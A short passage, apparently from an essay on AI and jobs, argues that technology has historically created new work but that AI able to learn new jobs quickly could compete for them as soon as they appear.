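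The main reason for hope about the longer run is that new technology has always created new kinds of work. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But the new jobs often go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers. History is also a poor guide because each earlier machine could do only what it was built to do, so only people could learn the new work. An AI system that learned new jobs as quickly and cheaply as people do would compete for those jobs as soon as they appeared.
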